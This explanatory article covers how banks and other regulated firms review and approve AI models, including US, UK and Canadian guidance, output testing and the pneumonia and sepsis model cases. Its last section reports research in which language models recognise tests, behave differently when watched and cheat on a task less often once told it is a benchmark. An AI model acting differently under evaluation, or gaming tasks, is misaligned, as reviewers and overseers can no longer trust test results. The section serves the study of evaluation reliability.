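# Can risk and compliance reviewers examine the AI models they approve? What sign-off requires in technical access

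## How regulated firms approve AI models

Banks, insurers, hospitals and other regulated firms use models to make or inform decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, what premium to charge, or which patient a doctor should see first. A model here is a calculation that takes in data about a case and returns an estimate, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Some models are short formulas that a person could work out on paper. Others, including most of what people now call AI, derive their calculation from past records and have thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are far too many for anyone to follow one by one.

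Before a regulated firm uses an AI model, named people or a committee sign off on it. They base their decision on a review, and the reviewers range from statisticians who can rerun the model to compliance officers who read a report about it. How much reviewers can find out depends on their skill, the access the firm gives them and what the rules require. Bank supervisors have written the most detailed rules, so banks are the clearest example of the process.

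### From developer to auditor

Banks usually divide control over a model among three groups, the "three lines of defence". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, names them in its guidelines for large banks as front line units, independent risk management and internal audit, according to Mondaq's *OCC proposes to raise threshold for applying guidelines establishing heightened standards*. The front line builds and uses the model, risk management and compliance challenge it, and audit checks that the first two lines did their work.

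A model starts with a developer in the front line, typically a data scientist. The developer receives a business request and a set of historical records, then makes most of the choices that shape the result, including which records and fields to train on, what type of model to use and how to handle missing values. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), describes model development as multidisciplinary and as involving "significant subjectivity". The developer also runs the first tests, often on records held back from training or taken from a later period, and writes the documentation that everyone later in the approval process relies on to some degree.

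The validator, a specialist separate from the developers, then tests the model's soundness and limits. For a model built in-house, the validator can normally get the documentation, the code, the training data and the model itself, which is enough to rerun the developer's tests, build a rival model for comparison, or look for weaknesses the documentation omits. The validator then reports what the model does well, where it fails, what the firm should fix, and whether it is fit for the proposed use. Validation generally comes before first use. The regulators accept that an urgent business need can justify using a model before it is validated, and in that case they suggest telling the people concerned about its limitations and restricting or closely monitoring its use.

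A compliance officer also belongs to the second line but has a different job and usually different training. The officer receives a description of the model's purpose, a list of its inputs, the validator's report or a summary of it, and perhaps results broken down by customer group. From these, the officer decides whether using the model would break a rule, for instance on discrimination, privacy or the firm's duties to explain decisions to customers. Compliance officers usually don't receive the code, and few could read it. So when a firm reports that "risk and compliance" reviewed a model, an outsider cannot tell whether a specialist spent six weeks with the code or a lawyer spent an afternoon with a summary. Often both happened, and the two reviews support very different conclusions.

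The approval committee, made up of senior people from the business, risk, compliance and technology, gives the formal sign-off. It has more authority over the model than anyone else in the approval chain, but the least contact with it. Its members get a pack of papers with the business case, the validator's main findings and the compliance opinion. They can approve the model, approve it with conditions such as a cap on loan size, or send it back.

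Internal auditors come in later and examine the process. Under the 2026 guidance, they evaluate whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow the policies, and they generally do not repeat development or validation work. They therefore work mostly from records of who did what and when, so a faulty model with a complete file can pass. This limit matters more if outside supervisors rely on audit work. Xiao (2026) reported in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that risk managers fear that US authorities are already substituting auditors for supervisors and that the practice could compromise the auditors' independence.

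Not every firm has all these people. In a small bank, one person may cover several of the roles, which the US guidance allows.

### A loan model with a hidden fault

A hypothetical example shows what reviewers can miss. A lender trains a model on records of 200,000 past loans to predict default. The field for the applicant's employer is blank in 10,000 of those records.

Of the 10,000 blanks, 9,000 belong to existing customers whom the lender had screened and then invited to borrow. The lender already knew their incomes, so their short form didn't ask about employment. Of these customers, 1% defaulted. The other 1,000 blanks came from ordinary applicants who skipped the question, many because they had no job, and 12% of these applicants defaulted. Of the 190,000 borrowers who named an employer, 5% defaulted.

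The training file has no column for pre-screening, so the two groups are mixed together. Of the 10,000 borrowers with a blank employer field, 90 from the first group and 120 from the second defaulted. That is a rate of 2.1%, less than half the rate among borrowers who named an employer. Unless another field separates the two groups, the model will learn to treat a blank employer field as a sign of safety. This pattern accurately describes the lender's past loans, but it is the wrong basis for lending because the screening, not the blank field, explains why the pre-screened customers were safe.

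Now the lender opens the product to the public through a website, where the employer question is optional. Nearly all the new applicants who leave it blank resemble the 12% group. The model gives them better scores than it gives otherwise similar applicants with a steady job.

The developer may have written the one line of code that handles blanks without much thought. The validator could find the problem only by asking about missing values and then finding out how the blanks arose. The compliance officer sees a list of inputs in which "employer" looks unremarkable. The committee sees an accuracy figure that is slightly higher on the historical data because of the fault, and the auditors find every form in place.

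### Output-level review, model-logic review and effective challenge

This chain involves two kinds of review. Output-level review judges a model by its results, on test cases or in use, without examining how it produces them. At the lender, a reviewer would compare predicted with actual defaults on several thousand loans that the developer kept out of training. Model-logic review examines how the model turns inputs into outputs, using its structure, parameters, code or training data, or explanations of its behaviour. Here the reviewer would check how a blank employer field affects the score, find that it lowers the predicted risk, and trace the blanks back to the short form.

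A validator with enough time and access can do either kind of review. A compliance officer mostly receives the results of output-level reviews done by others. Either kind can be thorough or superficial, and a careless look at the code can miss more than a well-designed set of test cases.

US regulators want model reviews to provide "effective challenge", which Federal Reserve guidance defines as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and get appropriate changes made, from development through to monitoring. Reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

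One person seldom has the expertise, independence and standing that effective challenge requires. A developer has the expertise but is not independent of the work. A junior validator may have both and still lose an argument with the head of lending. The compliance officer is independent and can often stop a launch on legal grounds, but cannot criticise the modelling. Committee members have the standing, but many have never built a model. In most firms, effective challenge therefore takes a group, and it depends on the person who can see a fault getting the finding intact to the person who can block the model. At the lender, a validator's remark about missing values on page 40 of a report has no effect if the committee's summary omits it.

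The regulators also wrote in 2026 that the quality of validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. A bank may read this as permission to move validators closer to the modelling teams, but it still has to keep them objective. The guidance lists misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as a conflict of interest to manage.

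### The US guidance of 2011 and its replacement

For fifteen years the central US text was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued jointly in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied its replacement, related documents followed, including a booklet for examiners and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. SR 11-7 also influenced how banks divide work between developers, validators and users. It called for business units to be able to question a model's assumptions when the outputs did not seem to make sense.

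On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 and withdrew the related documents. They expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks with many complex models. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it.

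Under SR 26-2, how closely a bank should examine a model depends on the model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk rises with complexity, the number of assumptions and poor data. Materiality depends on how much of the business relies on the model's outputs and for what purpose. The lender's default model would rate high on both if it decides a large share of the loan book. For a model it deems immaterial, a bank may need to do little more than list the model and monitor whether its use grows.

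Validation has three parts. In the conceptual soundness part, the validator assesses how the developer designed, built and tested the model, including the main modelling choices, the assumptions and the selection of data. Model-logic review belongs in this part. The validator should ask, for example, why 10,000 borrowers in the training data have no employer.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. For a model that predicts loan defaults, this means checking its predictions against repayments, either on old loans (back-testing) or on new ones over time. Testing on new loans is slow, because a borrower who will default in the second year looks fine in the first. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs well as products, customers and markets change. The lender's move from invited customers to the general public is one such change. A bank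 that monitored its applicants' data would notice a jump in blank employer fields well before the defaults occurred.

For conceptual soundness, the agencies' guidance treats evaluating a model's theory as important for some models, but suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A validator can check a simple credit formula against economic reasoning, such as the expectation that more debt relative to income means more risk. The alternatives matter a good deal for AI because a model that combines hundreds of fields through thousands of branching rules has little theory to check.

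One substitute, an interpretability measure such as a ranking of inputs by their influence on the score, gives at least a partial view of the model's logic. The other, benchmarking, is a form of output-level review that compares the model's outputs with those of another model. Suppose the lender's validator benchmarks the default model against a second one trained on the same 200,000 loans. Both will probably rate a blank employer field as safe, and their agreement will look like confirmation. It seems that a bank could complete the conceptual-soundness part of validation in good faith without anyone examining how the model reaches its outputs. The guidance does ask for critical analysis of the evidence from development, and a strict validator could use that sentence to insist on more, but a hurried one would not have to.

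SR 26-2 also gives a strict validator little leverage, because it sets no enforceable standards. The agencies wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. An examiner therefore cannot fault a lender merely for skipping a step in the guidance, but can do so if the omission amounts to an unsafe practice, such as pricing most of a loan book on an untested score. A validator who wants the training data has to argue from the bank's own policy or from the risk of a loss.

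### Examining generative and agentic systems

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending a payment with limited human direction. The agencies' stated reason is that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out suitable governance and controls for them from their general risk practices. SR 26-2 still covers other AI models, so it applies to the lender's default model but not to a chatbot that discusses the loan with the customer.

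In April the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, predicted that in the meantime examiners would still ask banks what their effective challenge for such systems consists of, on general safety and soundness grounds.

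The OCC gave a federal answer on 4 November 2026 in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, and it implies no particular level of ability. The OCC intends the document mainly for generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

The OCC's framework has sixteen components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, with less autonomy for the system, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff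 with internal drafts. Being hard to see inside therefore does not by itself put a system in a high tier, although Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) includes explainability among the factors a bank may weigh.

According to the law firm's summary, the framework treats some of the established model risk principles for development, validation and monitoring as "instructive". A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the use case, for reasons that include how fast the system changes, whether it gives the same answer twice, and how much the bank depends on a supplier's continuously updated model. The range, rigour and independence of testing may also vary with how material the use is. The framework places independent challenge and internal audit in a single component of its assurance group, alongside testing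 and documentation.

Under SR 26-2, a challenge must be sufficiently independent to be effective. The November framework instead lets a bank adjust the degree of independence to the stakes, which seems to let the developers of a low-stakes assistant do most of the testing themselves. Few people would object to that for an internal drafting tool. But if a bank puts a system in a low tier because it has misjudged what the system can do, the lighter review is less likely to correct the mistake.

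For more consequential uses, the framework emphasizes human oversight. Morrison Foerster distinguish human-in-the-loop control, where a person reviews and approves an output before anyone acts on it, from human-on-the-loop control, where a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. Both are controls on outputs and actions. A loan officer can approve recommendations case by case, and may catch an absurd one, without knowing how the system arrived at them.

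The framework has even less legal force than SR 26-2. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that it sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably still read it closely, since they can use its list of what examiners may look at to prepare for an examination. Schroeder (2026) noted in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such guidance, whether or not it is binding.

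State regulators moved first, in September 2026, when the umbrella group of the state banking agencies published the questions, documents and risk tiers that their examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). These agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them far below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reported that the guide covers the generative systems that federal model-risk guidance omits. By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and telling banks how they expected them to document its use, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). Questions and documents are practical for agencies that oversee thousands of small banks, but they mostly test a bank's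 account of its model. The invented lender's account is complete and honest, but it doesn't mention the blanks.

### Britain and Canada

Few other countries have model risk guidance that covers more than the calculation of capital requirements. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, published its principles for banks, SS1/23, in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has had a guideline, E-23, since 2017. It consulted on a much broader version in November 2023 and issued the final text in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027.

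The British and Canadian supervisors, the PRA and OSFI, address whether people can understand a model more directly than SR 26-2 does. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), which predates SR 26-2, describes both supervisors' texts. It was written for the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. The PRA describes explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and counts a lack of it among the things that make a model complex. Its principles also provide for independent review of whether models are sound, whereas most guidelines ask internal audit only to check the bank's process. In its 2023 draft, the version the paper covers, OSFI explicitly expects validators to ensure that relevant stakeholders can understand the model. Read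 literally, that would include the compliance officer and the committee.

The United States used to have something similar. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the OCC's 2021 booklet for examiners called for a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use. The OCC withdrew the booklet, along with other documents, in April 2026.

### Could strict explainability rules keep out better models?

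The withdrawal fits a wider argument about how much understanding a supervisor should demand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability, which people often confuse. Interpretability is how well a person can understand a model's inner workings. Explainability is how well a person can explain its output, including by describing its behaviour from outside. In their account, an interpretable model is always explainable, but a model can be explainable to some degree without being interpretable.

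Their argument is roughly that existing guidelines require, often implicitly, that a firm be able to explain how a model reached an outcome. A deep neural network, which passes data through many layers of interacting parameters, cannot meet that requirement on a strict reading, because no one can conclusively attribute an output to particular combinations of inputs. Techniques for explaining such models exist but can be inaccurate or unstable. Guidelines also direct the most intensive scrutiny to the riskiest models, and a lack of explainability raises a model's risk rating. They find it somewhat ironic that the rules make explainability most relevant for the models that lack it. They argue that a supervisor who strictly enforced these guidelines would keep complex models out of important decisions, including models that predict losses better than the simpler ones they would replace. Banks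 would then manage their risks less well, which is contrary to the rules' purpose.

The authors note the objection that complex models do not always predict better, a point OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, made in 2023. If a simple model does about as well, a strict rule sacrifices little accuracy. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a complex model predicts better in a given case. The authors' first proposal is that a firm that wants a complex model should have its developers justify it against simpler challengers across scenarios with substantially different inputs.

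One proposal would let a supervisor waive part of the explainability standard where a complex model is clearly and significantly better, provided that the shortfall in explainability is limited and proportionate to the risk of the use. In exchange, the firm would need safeguards, including frequent tests of whether the model's outputs stay consistent under varying conditions, some of them by third parties; continuing checks on outputs; stronger data governance and human oversight; and circuit breakers, which automatically halt the model in extreme situations. Where a use could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm should be ready to stop using the model quickly once a flaw appears. For models that set a bank's regulatory capital, the proposed options are to confine complex models to certain types of exposure or to apply a stricter floor to the capital figures they produce.

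There is a good case for some flexibility, because an outright ban would treat a well-tested fraud detector and an untested credit model alike. But most of the safeguards check only a model's outputs, and the lender's model shows how a fault could pass them. The waiver depends on superior performance, and misreading blank fields improves the model's performance on the lender's historical data. The model would also pass consistency tests, because it scores blank fields favourably every time. A slightly generous score for an unemployed applicant is not extreme enough to trigger a circuit breaker. Output checks would reveal the problem once enough of the new borrowers had defaulted.

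Two of the proposals could catch it sooner. A comparison with challenger models would help if one of the scenarios happened to include many blank employer fields from the general public, and if at least one challenger had not been trained on the same records. Data governance would help if someone were assigned to find out why fields are missing and had access to the training data and the people who designed the short form.

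## What testing a model's outputs can and cannot show

Most of what compliance officers and committee members read about a model comes from output-level review. This review includes several kinds of tests, which can give conflicting results for the same model.

### The standard tests

Testers usually start with held-out accuracy, which is measured on records that the developer kept out of training. The percentage of correct predictions is misleading when the outcome is rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts nobody will default is right 95% of the time. Testers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

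A model can rank borrowers well and still misjudge how risky they are. If someone halved every predicted probability, the AUC would stay the same, but the lender would charge too little interest. A calibration test checks whether predicted probabilities match actual default rates. For example, about 5% of the borrowers to whom the model assigns a 5% risk should default. Back-testing makes the same comparison on old loans.

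Testers can repeat any of these checks for separate groups, such as younger applicants or those who applied online. They can also run a sensitivity test, which changes one input and scores the case again. At the lender whose model scores applicants as safer when the employer field is blank, a tester could take 1,000 applications that name an employer, delete the name and rescore them. The predicted risk would fall, and the tester could ask why withholding information lowers it. This test needs no data on defaults and no access to the parameters, but it borders on model-logic review because it reveals something about how the model works.

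The results also depend on where the test cases come from. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explained in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that held-out testing guarantees only aggregate performance on future cases from the same source as the training data. A good result therefore doesn't rule out serious errors on a small group or poor performance on cases from a different source, and the lender has both problems.

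### How many clean tests rule out a rare fault

Some faults can be recognized from a single case, such as approving an applicant who is under the legal age. Suppose a tester runs n randomly chosen cases and finds no such fault. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is the upper limit on the fault rate at 95% confidence.

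A model can pass 300 tests without a fault and still have a fault rate of 1%. A lender that makes 100,000 decisions a year could therefore get 1,000 wrong despite a perfect test report. To lower that upper bound to 10 wrong decisions a year, the tester would need 30,000 tests without a fault.

The bound holds only if the cases are drawn at random from those the model will handle in use. It does not hold if the developer picked the 300 cases, or fixed the failures and then reran the same cases. The bound is also much weaker for small groups. If 2% of applicants leave the employer field blank, 300 random tests include about six of them, and six clean results are compatible with a fault rate of up to 39% in that group. A tester who suspects a problem in that group can learn far more by drawing all 300 cases from it.

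### Back-testing the loan model

A single loan can't show whether a model predicts defaults accurately, because a borrower with a 5% risk who defaults may simply have been unlucky. The tester has to compare the total number of defaults the model predicted with the number that occurred. For example, a lender could make 10,000 loans in a pilot on its public website and wait to see which borrowers default.

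For the 9,800 borrowers who named an employer, the model predicted a 5% default rate, and 5% defaulted. For the other 200, who left the employer field blank, it predicted 3%, and 12% defaulted. The standard error in the table is the typical gap between predicted and actual default rates that chance alone would produce if the predictions were right.

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Standard error | Gap, in standard errors |
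|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer named | 9,800 | 490 | 490 | 21.6 | 0 |
| Employer blank | 200 | 6 | 24 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| Whole pilot | 10,000 | 496 | 514 | 21.7 | 0.8 |

A committee that sees only the bottom row has no reason to worry, because the model predicted 18 too few defaults on a portfolio where chance routinely produces a gap of 22. The same shortfall is overwhelming evidence of a fault once someone looks at the 200 loans separately.

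The test for the whole portfolio would eventually detect the problem. With ten times as many loans in the same proportions, the overall gap would grow to about 2.6 standard errors, which most testers would investigate. By then the lender would have made 2,000 loans to people with a blank employer field, and 240 of those loans would have defaulted, compared with a predicted 60.

In this case, the lender could probably find the group without suspecting it beforehand. If the application has 40 fields, a computer can compare blank with completed entries for each field in seconds. About two of the 40 comparisons would exceed two standard errors by chance, but none is likely to reach seven. The search gets harder when a fault affects a combination of features. Forty yes-or-no fields produce 79,040 groups defined by three answers at once. More than 3,000 of those would exceed two standard errors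 by chance alone, and someone would have to decide which ones make sense.

The search also needs the pilot's data. In the lender's historical records, the blank-field group defaulted at 2.1%, and a model trained on those records would predict roughly that rate. So a validator who tested this group before launch, on held-out loans from those records, would have found the model well calibrated.

### The pneumonia model

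The lender's pilot eventually supplies the missing evidence, but in medicine collecting it can be unethical. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each input a weight.

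Another model in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers took this rule to the project's doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

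High accuracy on held-out patients did not reveal the flaw in the data, because those patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data. The model would presumably have passed a separate test on asthmatics too. To get data without this flaw, doctors would have had to vary patients' treatment, which Caruana and colleagues noted is usually unethical.

The project rejected the neural networks and used logistic regression instead. The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in a neural network, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For instance, pregnancy might also appear to lower risk if pregnant women received more aggressive treatment. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could see the weight and change it.

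The researchers inferred the networks' fault from the readable model. They could also have tested for it using only the networks' outputs, by scoring the same patients with and without asthma. But they would have needed a reason to pick asthma out of dozens of inputs, which the readable rule provided.

In the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a newer kind of interpretable model that displays each feature's effect as a graph. Its AUC of 0.858 was slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees and is hard to follow. The asthma pattern was still there. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Much like the lender's blank employer field, but in real data, a missing blood urea nitrogen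 measurement also lowered a patient's risk score, apparently because doctors don't order this common blood test for people who look healthy.

Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. In slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana called the original pneumonia model correct for actuarial purposes and good for health insurers, but said it needed repair before anyone based treatment on it. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they normally get. The held-out test measures how well the model predicts this, so an insurer can take a pass at face value.

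### Models that score alike and behave differently

In the loan and pneumonia cases, the misleading pattern improved the test score. D'Amour and colleagues studied a different problem, which they call underspecification. It occurs when many possible models fit the training data equally well and get the same test score, but behave differently elsewhere.

One of their examples is a standard epidemic model. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.2 with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.1 a day, and so does a β of 0.6 with a D of 2 days. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, but the first predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 1.5%. Testing the model against data from the early weeks cannot show which prediction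 is right.

Large machine-learning models can have more adjustable parameters than training records, so the data cannot determine all of them. To see how much this matters, the researchers trained the same model several times on the same data, changing little except the random numbers used to start training. They then compared the copies on ordinary held-out data and on "stress tests" designed to check a particular requirement.

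Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease had similar AUCs on a standard set of 3,712 images. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their results varied more, and the smaller sample doesn't fully explain the difference. Accuracy on one of the darker skin types also varied among ten copies of a model for skin conditions, though the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

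The kidney example is the closest to a sign-off problem. The team trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main accuracy measure. Hospitals tend to run routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones on patients who worry the staff, so the timing of a test reflects the ward's routines as well as the patient's condition. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the versions performed worse and their scores varied more. Two versions that differed only in their random starting numbers mostly changed their decisions at different points in patients' records. At a hospital with different ward routines, one version could work well and the other badly, and the original test would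 not show which was better.

These models date from 2020 or earlier, but the problem isn't specific to them. A stress-test result used for sign-off therefore applies only to the trained copy that was tested. If a lender retrains its model every quarter, last quarter's results don't carry over, even if the code is the same.

D'Amour and colleagues mostly propose more output testing as the remedy, with tests that match what the application requires. Whoever designs these tests must also know what to look for, which for the kidney model means knowing how wards schedule blood tests. Passing one stress test was often a poor predictor of passing another. Fixing the problem may not make the model less accurate. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without the time of day predicted just as well on the ordinary test.

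### Outside tests of the Epic sepsis model

Output testing has also caught problems missed during approval. In 2018 Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan, compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients. About one alerted patient in eight had sepsis. Of the 843 cases the model caught, only 183 involved patients who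 had not received timely antibiotics.

The researchers needed only scores and patient records for this. They disagreed with Epic about what counted as sepsis and when it began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A reviewer who reads only the accuracy figure cannot see how the outcome was defined.

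Even a sound test result can go out of date. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan's hospital paused the model's alerts in April 2020 because nurses said there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, and the pandemic's change in the mix of patients may have caused the excess alerts.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own records. The new version did better than the first at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The improvement roughly matches what Epic reported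 from its own tests.

The sites still needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could alert at 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold. Between 74% and 87% of alerted patients did not develop sepsis. The validation also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the developer does not consider their scores reliable. This exclusion removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

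A model's measured performance also depends on how its scores are counted. At Emory, the AUC was 0.90 when the researchers counted each hospital visit once, as a success if the model had flagged the patient at any time before sepsis began, and 0.76 when they counted every 15-minute score separately. The first figure suits a hospital that wants a daily watchlist, and the second is closer to the experience of a nurse who receives the alerts.

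The sepsis studies worked because it was clear within days whether a patient had developed sepsis, and because hospitals used their own data to check the developer's figures. A lender waits a year or more for comparable evidence. Organisations also may not act on the evidence once they have it. According to Epic, more than 100 were still using the first version of the model as of August 2025.

### The case for judging a model by its results

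There is a serious argument that output testing should be the foundation of any review. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should at minimum be able to choose a system's inputs and see its outputs. If a test yields a bad output, the system certainly produced it, whereas evidence from code or documents leaves more room for dispute about what the system would do. The same test works on a short formula and on a neural network, and it still works after the developer changes the method. It is also fairly cheap, protects trade secrets, and can cover situations that have not yet arisen.

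Some laws also require tests of a tool's results. New York City's Local Law 144, as Cen and Alur described it in 2024, requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools before first use and every year after that. The auditor tests whether the tool has a disparate impact on protected groups, meaning that it selects people from some groups at lower rates than others. To measure those rates, the auditor has to run the tool or examine its past decisions. Reading the code would not be enough, because a tool can ignore sex and still favour men if it relies on something that differs between men and women, such as unbroken employment.

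Cen and Alur accept that testing a model's outputs cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that it may not provide the explanation a person needs to contest a decision. They suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption serves as a legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof.

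In the lender's pilot, the committee's decision depends on that presumption. If the committee assumes the model is sound until someone proves otherwise, it keeps the model in use despite a gap of 0.8 standard errors. If the developer instead has to show that predictions hold up for every group of, say, 200 or more borrowers, the committee can't approve the model until someone produces the blank-field row. The data and the level of access are the same in both cases, so a firm that can't give its reviewers more access can still shift the burden of proof to the developer.

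### When a model can recognise a test

Output testing measures actual behaviour only if the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. The lender's loan-default model does, because it applies the same calculation to the same fields wherever they come from. A language model, such as a chatbot that discusses the loan with the customer, processes the whole conversation, which may contain signs of a test, and could therefore behave differently than it would in use.

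Many models can pick up signs of a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models read transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and judged which was which. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The researchers asked the models to make this judgement, so the study did not measure whether a model would raise the question itself or act on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that how well a model recognises a test and how much it changes its behaviour in one can diverge substantially.

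The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. So a test can also make a model look less safe than it is, if the model misidentifies the test's purpose.

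Other results fit the original worry better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. The work covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that control robots, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but suspicion did not seem to affect outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, but guessed that it was probably expected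 to pour the liquid, and poured it.

A bank that rents a language model will probably rely in part on the developer's published safety tests, but these may not be enough to decide whether to approve the model. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reported that awareness of a test seemed to shape Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how much its behaviour changed or in which direction. Without knowing the direction, a validator can't tell whether to read the test results as too favourable or too harsh.

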